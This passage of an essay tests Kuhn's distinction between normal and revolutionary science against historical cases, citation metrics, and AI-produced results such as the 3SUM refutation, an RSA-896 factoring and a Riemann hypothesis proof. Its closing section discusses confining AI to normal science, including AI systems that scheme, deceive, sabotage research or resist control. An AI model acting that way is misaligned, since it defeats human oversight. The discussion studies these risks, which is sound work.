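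| Replacement | Guiding assumptions change abruptly and totally | They do not (Laudan, Toulmin) |

Testing Kuhn in this way is awkward because two of the theses that Laudan and colleagues attribute to him seem to conflict. One is that scientists introduce new assumptions only once the old ones are in difficulty. The other is that people suggest new assumptions, and others ignore them, long before then. Aristarchus's proposal that the earth moves confirms the second thesis but contradicts the first, unless "introduce" means more than "suggest".

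Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan published the tests in 1988 as *Scrutinizing Science*, a collection of case studies. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, explains that the three wanted to test theories of science the way scientists test hypotheses, by deducing their consequences and checking them. They preferred historical cases to surveys because they considered scientists' memories notoriously unreliable. Perry is concerned that only one scholar wrote each case study and that the project's reliance on the physical sciences may have affected its conclusions.

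The editors concluded that large-scale theories exist and guide research in the physical sciences. This supports Kuhn against anyone who doubts that scientists work within frameworks. But they found no support for the claim that anomalies matter little to scientists. That result counts more against Lakatos, who thought a successful programme could ignore its anomalies, than against Kuhn, who thought scientists set most of them aside but worried about persistent ones.

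The chapter about Planck and the origin of quantum theory supported Feyerabend's view of rival theories. It argued that scientists come to see a fundamental doctrine as gravely problematic when a successful or very promising alternative forces them to. On this view, a crisis cannot start without a rival theory, whereas Kuhn expected the crisis to produce the rival.

Carleton Perrin's chapter on the chemical revolution is more damaging, because Kuhn had used the same case as a model. Kuhn placed the crisis in the early 1770s. Building on Perrin's research, Blumenthal (2013) argues in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* that French chemists had no general sense of crisis until after 1785. Lavoisier's 1774 book dissented only slightly from the phlogiston theory. In 1777 he wrote that the theory would be shaken to its foundations if he could explain combustion without phlogiston. His colleagues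 then became cooler towards him, and he avoided confronting them for six years. He could complete his theory only when he learned in 1783 that water is a compound. In 1785 he declared phlogiston imaginary, and the quarrel began. His assistant Antoine Fourcroy recalled that Lavoisier had been alone in his opinion from 1777 to 1785. Perrin listed a few earlier converts, but Blumenthal doubts them, since one kept his views to himself and another died in 1780.

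In 2008, Paul Hoyningen-Huene defended the chemical revolution as an excellent example of Kuhn's theory, with the crisis fully under way by the mid-1770s. He relied on the fact that metals gain weight when roasted. Blumenthal replies that chemists could adjust the phlogiston theory to fit this fact, as Kuhn had acknowledged. Blumenthal's argument is stronger, because a crisis requires a widespread loss of confidence and only Lavoisier noticed one.

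So in chemistry the rival theory caused the crisis, as Watkins had suggested could happen. But the case does not disprove the claim that normal and revolutionary periods are separate. Chemists argued much more about fundamentals after 1785 than before, and they were aware of the change. Priestley, who was on the losing side, wrote in 1796 that the revolution had been great, sudden and general. The community changed theories abruptly, though Lavoisier had taken more than a decade to work out the new one.

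Blumenthal also finds that the experiments fit Kuhn's categories badly. Kuhn said that normal science does not aim at new sorts of phenomena, but chemists who believed in phlogiston discovered one new gas after another, using much the same methods before the supposed crisis as after it. Lavoisier, the revolutionary, spent much of his time measuring known reactions more precisely, which looks like normal science. As with Faraday, no one could have told from Lavoisier's experiments alone what he was trying to do.

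Kuhn's thesis about communication also did poorly. Hull, who had studied how scientists argue, reported in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* (1992) that confusion was as common among scientists who shared a paradigm as between those who did not. He called his study only semi-systematic but knew of no better one. He also cited the nineteenth-century dispute over the age of the earth. Physicists thought the earth was at most about a hundred million years old, and Darwin's followers thought it was several times older. The two sides used different methods and exemplars, yet they "were able to disagree with each other just fine". This is evidence against a complete breakdown in communication, a claim Kuhn had stopped defending by 1969.

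Hull gives the example of the American geneticist T. H. Morgan, who designed experiments on fruit flies to support his basic beliefs but was led by the results to give up nearly all of them. Few scientists have changed their views so much, yet Morgan did so one belief at a time and reported no conversion.

The physicist and philosopher James Cushing compared some of the theses with recent theoretical physics and concluded that such tests may be largely inconclusive. For example, a historian of the chemical revolution who has all the dates still has to decide whether a ten-year change was abrupt, and whether to start counting when Lavoisier began his research or when other chemists joined him. Hull pointed out another difficulty, which is that writers on science usually hedge their claims. A single counterexample can refute a universal claim, but testing a hedged one requires knowing how often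 something happens, and a collection of case studies is too small to show that.

### Conventional and unusual combinations

Publication data can supply the numbers. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and three colleagues published a study of 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They looked at the journals that each paper cited, two at a time, and asked how often other papers cited the same pair. They then compared that frequency with what they would expect if citations were shuffled at random:

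*z* = (observed − expected)/*σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation over many random shufflings. A high *z* means that authors often cite the two journals together, and a negative *z* that they do so less often than chance would predict. Uzzi's group called a paper conventional if its median pair had a high *z*, and novel if at least its most unusual tenth of pairs had negative values. A paper could be both. They then calculated what share of each group was among the 5% most cited papers.

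| | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were therefore mostly conventional, with a few unusual combinations. This fits Feyerabend's suggestion that the two components of science can both appear in a single piece of work. But citing an unusual pair of journals is very weak evidence that anybody questioned a framework. An ecologist who borrows a statistical method from economics will cite an odd pair of journals without challenging ecology or economics.

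In a 2015 study, Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analyzed more than six million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry, published between 1934 and 2008. They linked two chemicals in a network whenever an abstract mentioned both, then checked whether each paper added to the network or repeated what was already there. More than 60% of the papers made no new connection. Innovative papers received more citations on average, but not enough to make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. Winners of scientific prizes had taken such risks more often than other scientists.

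These results count against Popper's claim that normal science is not the norm, if repeating known connections is a sign of normal science. They are weaker evidence about where normal science ends. A biochemist who first connects a known drug with a known enzyme has made an innovation by Foster's measure, but has most likely solved a puzzle, which is the work of normal science.

### The disruption index

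The measure closest to Kuhn's idea of replacement is the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017 for patents. It depends on whether people who cite a paper still cite the older works on which it was based. *Innovation beyond intention* (2024) sorts the later works into three groups: those that cite only the paper in question (*i*), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (*j*), and those that cite only its references (*k*). If *N* is the number of works in each group, the index is

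*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*)/(*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*).

Suppose that five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its references, and three cite only the references. Then

*D* = (5 − 2)/(5 + 2 + 3) = 0.3.

The index is 1 if everyone cites the new paper and forgets its references, and −1 if everyone who cites either cites both.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and Evans applied the index in 2019 to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to disrupt existing ideas and large teams to develop them. In one of their examples, a 1987 paper by Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld on why systems such as sandpiles drift to the brink of an avalanche scored 0.86. A 1995 paper on a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted seventy years earlier, scored −0.58. That experiment was superb normal science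 in Kuhn's terms and helped to win a Nobel Prize, so a low score does not mean that a result is unimportant.

Scores on the index do not always match philosophers' judgments about what was revolutionary. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA received a highly disruptive score of 0.62 in a later study, but Wray, following Bird, thinks their discovery was not a revolution because it did not replace an earlier paradigm. Researchers may stop citing older work because they reject it, or because a newer paper is a more convenient starting point.

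### The dispute over falling scores

In the later study, published in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk measured the disruption of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. Their 2021 preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, includes checks with other databases and normalised versions of the index, which also showed the decline. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously.

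Critics objected that the index falls even if science does not change. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) made this argument first, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) developed it by rewriting the formula:

*D* = *D*′/(1 + *R*), where *D*′ = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*)/(*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ*) and *R* = *Nₖ*/(*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ*).

*D*′ always lies between −1 and 1, but *R* has no upper limit. As scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists, more of them will cite a paper's references without citing the paper, so *R* grows and *D* shrinks towards zero. In the invented example, ten more papers that cite only the older works would cut the score from 0.3 to 0.15, although nobody had changed their opinion of the new paper.

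Another objection concerned faulty data. A paper with no references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because later papers cannot also cite its references. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to the shrinking share of such papers in the database. Park's group had mistakenly left them out of its graphs of the scores but kept them in the averages. Most of the original documents did have references, but the database had missed them. When the critics measured disruption ten years after publication, 98% of the papers and 87% of the patents with a score of 1 had no recorded references.

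Park's group replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains statistically significant after excluding these works, and that the critics' own data contained far more of them. They also listed more than ninety other supporting studies. One compared 4,114 car models from 2014 to 2023 instead of using citations, and found that earlier models were more likely to be disruptive. The objection about references doesn't apply to that study, but data on car models from a single decade are poor evidence about physics since 1945.

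Other measures mostly show the same trend. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) found a decline in nearly all the alternatives it tested, though some agreed poorly with the original index about individual papers. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, includes a study of 463,000 physics papers that found a decline from about the 1960s, using a measure meant to be robust to changes in the number of references. But many of these studies use the same few databases, so their results are not independent.

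By 2026 the argument had moved on to what the index means. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) calls the idea of disruption too vague to measure, and warns against using the index to justify policies such as mandatory retirement. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (November 2026) describes a rival index by Huang and Xie that is much better at identifying work that won Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards. But this index gives every reference equal weight, so a large number of obscure references can outweigh the few a paper depends on, which may make an incremental paper look disruptive. The November study set two standards for a good index and found that none of the several well-known indices it tested met both.

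Average disruption scores have fallen in many data sets, but nobody has established that this reflects a decline in revolutionary work. Even if it did, it would not settle the dispute with Kuhn. The fall could mean that revolutions had become rarer or that every paper had become slightly more conservative. The steady number of highly disruptive papers fits a third possibility, that revolutions are as frequent as ever but the amount of normal science has grown.

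### One spread or two clusters

A graph of the scores has one large peak near zero, whereas one might expect two peaks if normal and revolutionary papers were clearly separate groups. In a study of radiology papers from 1954 to 2014, which the 2026 inventory summarises, most scores were negligible or negative. There is also a peak at exactly 1, but the dispute over faulty data showed that it consists almost entirely of papers with no recorded references. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity falls in this peak too, because it cites no other publications.

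A single peak does not prove that there is only one kind of thing. Suppose that two equally large groups each have a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and that their averages are *μ*₁ and *μ*₂. Their combined distribution has only one peak if

|*μ*₁ − *μ*₂| ≤ 2*σ*.

In many countries men are on average about 13 cm taller than women, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of about 7 cm. Because the difference between the averages is less than twice the standard deviation, a graph of adult heights has one peak, but this doesn't show that sex is a matter of degree. Revolutionary papers would be even harder to see in a graph because they are rare. If one paper in 10,000 were revolutionary, a sample of 25 million would contain 2,500 of them, too few to make a visible bump even if they all had similar scores.

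Two peaks would not prove Kuhn right either, as the papers with missing references show. Deciding whether there are two kinds of scientific change requires knowing how papers differ, for example whether they force scientists to reclassify things, as well as their scores.

Those who think novelty is a matter of degree also have to say what they are measuring. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study by Evans and others in which older scientists made more new links between previously unconnected work (novelty), while younger ones were more likely to replace established ideas (disruption). Because the two measures moved in opposite directions with age, a single scale from normal to revolutionary could not rank these scientists.

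Publication data could test the claim of separate periods more directly. Kuhn's revolutions happen to communities, so researchers would have to follow a single specialty over decades and check whether its disruptive papers came in bursts. However, the index cannot identify a revolution while it is under way, because it depends on later citations, which a new paper does not yet have. *Innovation beyond intention* compares patents' scores after five and ten years to measure how much the scores change.

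### Size and kind in the Polydoxon

In *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026), the American physicist James Wells separates the size of an advance from its kind. He starts from the fact that many theories in fundamental physics fit all the evidence. He calls the structured set of these theories the Polydoxon, from the Greek for "many beliefs". A theory belongs to the Polydoxon if its adjustable quantities, such as the masses of particles, can be set so that its predictions agree with every known observation.

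Physicists can change the Polydoxon by adding theories, eliminating them, or reconfiguring it, which means finding new connections among its theories. They can also make what Wells calls enabling moves, which prepare for later changes. Bell's theorem was one, because it allowed experimenters to rule out a large class of theories. Wells associates normal science with reconfiguring and enabling, and revolutionary science with novel additions and radical eliminations. Each can be incremental or exceptional, and he thinks Kuhn held the same view of normal and revolutionary science.

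Wells is right about Kuhn, who counted small revolutions from the beginning and admired great puzzle-solvers. But Wells draws the line between normal and revolutionary science in a different place than Kuhn did. He treats the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 as a radical elimination because it ruled out every theory without that particle. Physicists had been looking for it for decades, and finding it confirmed the theory that most of them already used. Kuhn would surely have classed it with neon, as a predicted discovery that filled a known gap.

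The words "novel" and "radical" also bring back Toulmin's question about the size of a break. Particle physicists regularly rule out some values of a theory's adjustable quantities, which Wells counts as shrinking the Polydoxon. If only radical eliminations are revolutionary, someone has to say how many theories must be eliminated.

Reconfiguring is easier to distinguish from the rest, because it changes how physicists understand their theories without changing which ones are viable. Wells's example is Kenneth Wilson's work on the renormalization group, which won a Nobel Prize in 1982 and shows how different theories at high energies can lead to the same theory at low ones. The discovery that neutrinos have mass, which won another in 2015, instead eliminated the theories in which they have none. Wells draws most of his evidence from prizes of this sort, so most of his cases are exceptional,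 but they are enough to show that two very large advances can differ in kind.

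## Whether recent AI research counts as normal or revolutionary

Wells's separation of size from kind also helps in judging research by AI systems. People often say that such systems can do normal science but cannot change a framework. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued this in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*. He wrote that he had been an excellent student but then a mediocre researcher. He thought language models were excellent students too, good at questions whose answers somebody already knows. He expected AI companies to end up with "yes-men on servers", whereas he thought a breakthrough needs someone like Copernicus, who doubts what everyone has learned.

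The computer scientist Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, accepts that AI can speed up normal science but thinks it is unproven that AI can produce paradigm shifts. His main reason is that a language model recombines what it was trained on, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon their ideas of space and time. But recombining existing ideas can force people to abandon others, as when Einstein gave up absolute time to keep both Maxwell's equations and the old principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion. Jeannot himself reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply there.

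Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test. Train a system only on what people knew in about 1911, and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Jeannot suggests a similar test with special relativity and the data available up to 1905. Hassabis's version would be easier to mark. Lorentz already had most of the formulas of special relativity, so a system could reproduce them without any new idea about time. A theory of gravity equivalent to Einstein's has to predict that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra

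Δ*φ* = 6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

radians per revolution, where *M* is the sun's mass, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* its eccentricity. This adds up to 43 seconds of arc per century, the discrepancy that astronomers had already measured.

Either test would be hard to run, because modern training text contains the answer and far less text survives from before 1911 to train a model on. A failure would also show very little, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Three results from the autumn of 2026 are more informative.

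### Two hypotheses about running time

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. Theorists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

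The improvement is absurdly small. For 3SUM it divides the number of steps by *n*^0.0008, so to halve the work the list would need

2^(1/0.0008) = 2^1250 ≈ 10^376

numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

The hypotheses nevertheless mattered a great deal to fine-grained complexity, the specialty that studies exactly how fast computers can solve particular problems. Its researchers could seldom prove outright that a problem was hard, so they proved conditional results. For example, they showed that a substantially faster way of deciding whether any three of *n* points lie on one line would give a faster method for 3SUM. As long as people believed the 3SUM hypothesis, this theorem gave them a good reason to stop looking for a faster way to solve the points problem. The theorem is still true, but it no longer gives them that reason.

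If this was a revolution, it was limited to that specialty. It also fails Kuhn's later test of a change in vocabulary, because "running time" and "reduction" mean what they meant before. Some problems have moved from one class to another, much as Uranus moved from the stars to the planets. Theorists also called these assumptions hypotheses and knew they might be false, whereas in Kuhn's normal science nobody tests the framework. But calling them hypotheses doesn't show how theorists treated them. If most theorists had given up looking for faster methods, the hypotheses were working like part of a paradigm.

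### A factoring record

An RSA encryption key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can break the key. Researchers measure their progress by factoring numbers from a published list. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent Devin, and on 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

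The best general method known for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. Its cost grows roughly as

exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this estimate, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use.

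The factorization is a very clear case of normal science. Everybody knew the factors existed, and if the attempt had failed, people would have blamed the programming or the hardware, not number theory. Yet it gives anyone still relying on a 1,024-bit key good reason to replace it, whereas the new exponents for 3SUM don't require any software changes.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function begins as the sum

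*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every *s* at which the function is zero has real part ½. The conjecture limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes its first form as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He and others ran independent checks, and the proof passed. By 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines.

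Partial results had come first. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that a research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proved to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), an AI system proved a weaker statement, that all the zeros stay a fixed distance away from real part 1. The two results do not lie on a single scale of progress, because even a proof for 100% of the zeros could have left infinitely many exceptions, just as 100% of whole numbers, in the limit, are not perfect squares, although infinitely many are. So the size of a step can be hard to define even within a single problem.

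*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest bounds certain sums over the primes up to *x* by about *x*^(½+*ε*), for any small *ε*, throughout long stretches of *x*. The second uses this bound to rule out zeros with real part *β* greater than ½, since such a zero would make a sum of this kind swing by about *x*^*β* and exceed the bound somewhere. The third uses a symmetry that Riemann knew. If *ρ* is a zero then so is 1 − *ρ*, so ruling out zeros to the right of the critical line also rules out those to the left.

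The ceiling comes from established tools, including theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about function fields, in an announcement quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method depends on functions that are zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. The proof imitates it with a chain of about √*X* theta lifts for a sum of length *X*. Claude suggested using a chain that long, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

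In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, concludes that the proof needed no new type of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, but may well have made a new connection. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, with steps in 12 fields and 29% of its links joining different fields. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that he did the sorting automatically, from the names of files and theorems.

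The result is hard to call revolutionary in Kuhn's sense, because nobody has had to give up a belief. Most number theorists already thought the hypothesis was true, and many had proved theorems that assumed it. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller showed that a certain fast test for primes always gives the right answer if the generalised hypothesis holds, which the new proof also covers. Such theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. The conditional theorems about 3SUM instead had their assumption disproved, although the everyday work of the two specialties had been much alike. The practical gain is small, since mathematicians have had another fast test for primes that is always right since 2002.

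The historian Michael Crowe argued in 1975 that revolutions never occur in mathematics, because a revolution has to discard something and mathematicians keep their old theorems, though he allowed for revolutions in their methods. Whether the Riemann proof brings such a revolution depends on what other people can do with it, and they don't understand it well enough yet. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

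In Kuhn's terms, the Riemann proof is a solved problem but not yet an exemplar. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) call such results "verified but rootless". They cite Tao's observation that people who prompt an AI system for a result often cannot answer questions about it or give talks on it, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow. They also suggest that the unstated preferences guiding the system's search now play the tacit role of a paradigm. That stretches the word too far, because a paradigm is something a community shares and teaches its students, and nobody can learn mathematics by inspecting a model's weights. The proof did attract a great deal of follow-up work within a fortnight, but the most famous problem in mathematics is not a typical case.

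The proof astonished people because of when and how it was found. Mowshowitz reports that a week earlier forecasters had expected one in about 2035. But the proof confirmed what mathematicians had always supposed about the primes, whereas X-rays had shocked physicists because of what they revealed about nature.

### Three different scales

| Result | Size of step | Conceptual change | Practical consequence |
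|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Exponents fall by less than 0.001 | One specialty loses two working assumptions | None |
| RSA-896 | Record rises by 67 bits | None | 1,024-bit keys come within reach |
| Riemann hypothesis | A full proof replaces partial results | Unclear until people understand the proof | Little so far |

Each of the three results currently ranks highest on a different scale. Ranking them on a single scale from normal to revolutionary would require deciding how many bits of an encryption key count as much as one lost hypothesis. Novelty could still be a matter of degree on each scale taken separately.

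By most of Kuhn's criteria all three results are normal science, so Wolf and Jeannot's claim still holds. But it is a much weaker claim than it seemed, because "only normal science" does not mean modest results. Wolf's complaint about questions also holds, since people had posed all three problems. Riemann posed the hypothesis himself, theorists had posed the 3SUM problem long ago, and the RSA numbers came from a published list. Claude also did not work alone on the Riemann proof. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

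### Kuhn's categories as working labels

Some researchers now use Kuhn's terms to sort AI systems before anyone knows what the systems will discover. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 54 papers describing 59 systems and related artefacts, and assigned each system a dominant mode. The three modes are puzzle-solving, which has stable goals and predefined criteria of success; anomaly evaluation, which means judging uncertain or contested claims; and paradigm-shift exploration, an open-ended search for new concepts or directions. The researchers note that these are "not strict boundaries", since a project may pass from one mode to another.

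The labels correspond loosely to Kuhn's concepts. Most of the systems classed under "anomaly evaluation" review manuscripts or estimate how novel they are. Kuhn's anomalies were unexpected findings about nature, and a paper that divides its referees usually isn't an anomaly in that sense.

The third mode has a worse problem because it includes FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that write many computer programs and keep the ones that score best on an automatic test. Under the survey's own rules, work with predefined criteria of success, including constrained optimisation, counts as puzzle-solving, and Kuhn would surely have classified both systems that way.

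The labels describe what a system is for, so people can apply them at the time, whereas historians can usually call work "revolutionary" only in hindsight. But the aim of a piece of research is a poor guide to its outcome. Planck and Bohr both began with puzzles, and their work led to a revolution. A system built to look for new directions may find none worth following. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which experts compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from human specialists, without knowing the source of each idea. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. This is some evidence against the view that models can only repeat what is familiar, though a new framework requires much more than a novel idea.

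Liang and colleagues did not measure whether independent raters would choose the same labels, and they leave this to future work. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that each rater calls 60% of systems puzzle-solving and 20% each of the others. They would then agree on 44% by chance, and if they actually agreed on 75%, kappa would be only (0.75 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.55.

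The kappa value would matter in practice because the survey recommends a different kind of human oversight for each mode. A low kappa could mean that the modes have no sharp boundary, but it could also mean that the raters read vague definitions differently, or that one was thinking of a system's routine steps and the other of its most adventurous ones. Having them label each step separately would help distinguish these explanations.

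## Whether a continuum defeats plans to confine AI to normal science

Liang and colleagues recommended a different kind of human oversight for each sort of AI research. A stricter policy would let AI systems solve puzzles but forbid them to work on new frameworks. Many AI safety researchers fear systems that plan far ahead to bring about some outcome, because such a system might deceive people or resist control whenever that served its plan. If ordinary research doesn't need such planning, confining AI to it looks like a way to reduce the danger.

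The argument for confinement has three premises:

1. Solving puzzles does not require long-range planning over outcomes.
2. Changing a framework does require it.
3. People can tell in advance which of the two a piece of research will turn out to be.

If all three are true, an AI system that only solves puzzles should be safer than one that may do any research. But if research runs continuously from the routine to the revolutionary, there may be no boundary at which to stop the system. Writers on AI safety have defended or attacked parts of this argument, mostly for other purposes.

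### Carlsmith, Bengio and Yudkowsky

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that much research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, looks like normal science. He classifies research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only check whether a number has improved, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the future, they can only think and argue about the work.

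Carlsmith's distinction between conceptual research and other research differs from Kuhn's between revolutionary and normal science. Carlsmith describes Einstein's work on relativity as a giant conceptual breakthrough, but doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with experiments and mathematics. His distinction therefore groups one of the most famous revolutions in physics with Cavendish's measurement of a constant.

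He also does not want to confine AI to normal science. He hopes AI will automate the research that is easy to check, and people will then use it to improve their methods for judging the rest. For example, they could leave recent results in string theory out of a system's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce those results. If the physicists can, the same methods might help people judge conceptual research.

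Carlsmith comes closest to a confinement plan when he discusses systems that may be scheming, or secretly working to gain power. He would use such a system, if at all, for research that people can check very thoroughly, because they would have a better chance of noticing sabotage. He finds even this scary and thinks it should be temporary. He doesn't claim that checkable research needs less planning.

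In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. They restrict the system's agency, meaning its ability to change the world to achieve goals, but not its novelty, so a Scientist AI could propose a replacement for general relativity. They argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency, which contradicts the premise that changing a framework requires long-range planning.

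Designing an experiment does involve some planning, but it can be very short-range. A standard method is to choose the experiment *e* that should reduce uncertainty the most:

gain(*e*) = *H*(*T*) − E[*H*(*T* | result of *e*)],

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which theory *T* is true, and E stands for the average over possible results. If two theories are equally likely, *H*(*T*) is 1 bit. An experiment for which both predict the same result gains nothing, while one that is certain to decide between them gains the whole bit. The calculation looks only one result ahead, and it is the same whether the theories differ over a detail or over the nature of space.

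Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, was more pessimistic in a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought AI might become much better than people at understanding the world before it became good at pursuing long-term goals. He argued that humans evolved in conditions that rewarded seeking power, while a system that learned only to answer scientific questions would not have developed under such conditions. Yudkowsky thought Ngo underestimated how much the two abilities have in common. He considered proving theorems the least dangerous task, analysing data that the AI had no part in collecting more dangerous, and designing experiments more dangerous still, because it means searching for actions based on their consequences.

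Yudkowsky compared the problem to an AI that only ever drives red cars but has nearly all the abilities it would need to drive a blue one. Similarly, a rule about which research a system may do need not change what the system is able to do. Carlsmith reports a blunter version of this view, "If science then scheming", on which any AI that does serious science as well as the best humans will scheme by default. He doesn't analyse it in depth, but notes that it implies strong predictions about which sorts of science are possible without schemers.

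Yudkowsky attacked the premise that puzzle-solving needs no dangerous planning, and his doubts would remain even if Kuhn's divide were sharp. Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, appealed to a continuum. He said that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, and that a system might have only a little ability to reason about its effects on the world. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying ability, since asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would be asking for almost as much as asking for a hundred. A continuum of planning ability would help a confinement plan, because people could stop partway along it.

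### Conceptual thinking inside normal science

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, objected to Carlsmith's essay. He argues in a comment that normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress (*All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*).

Wentworth was trying to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals after releasing them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. He thinks the lower figure comes from measuring how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. The researchers had assumed that it leaves by reabsorption, but it probably drifts out. Wentworth imagined a scientist called Emma who trusts only experiments. She would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. To find the mistake, she would have to suspect that one experiment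 was not measuring what the researchers thought it was.

Carlsmith agreed about the thinking, but replied that he had defined conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, regardless of the kind of thought involved. If an AI system suggested that the chemical drifts out of the gap, people could plausibly test that.

Wentworth was not satisfied, because he can usually check a system's claim that a paper is missing something, but when the system says the paper looks good, he cannot check that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that, if the systems aren't scheming, this problem seems no harder for alignment than for other research that companies want to automate, such as finding a better design for language models.

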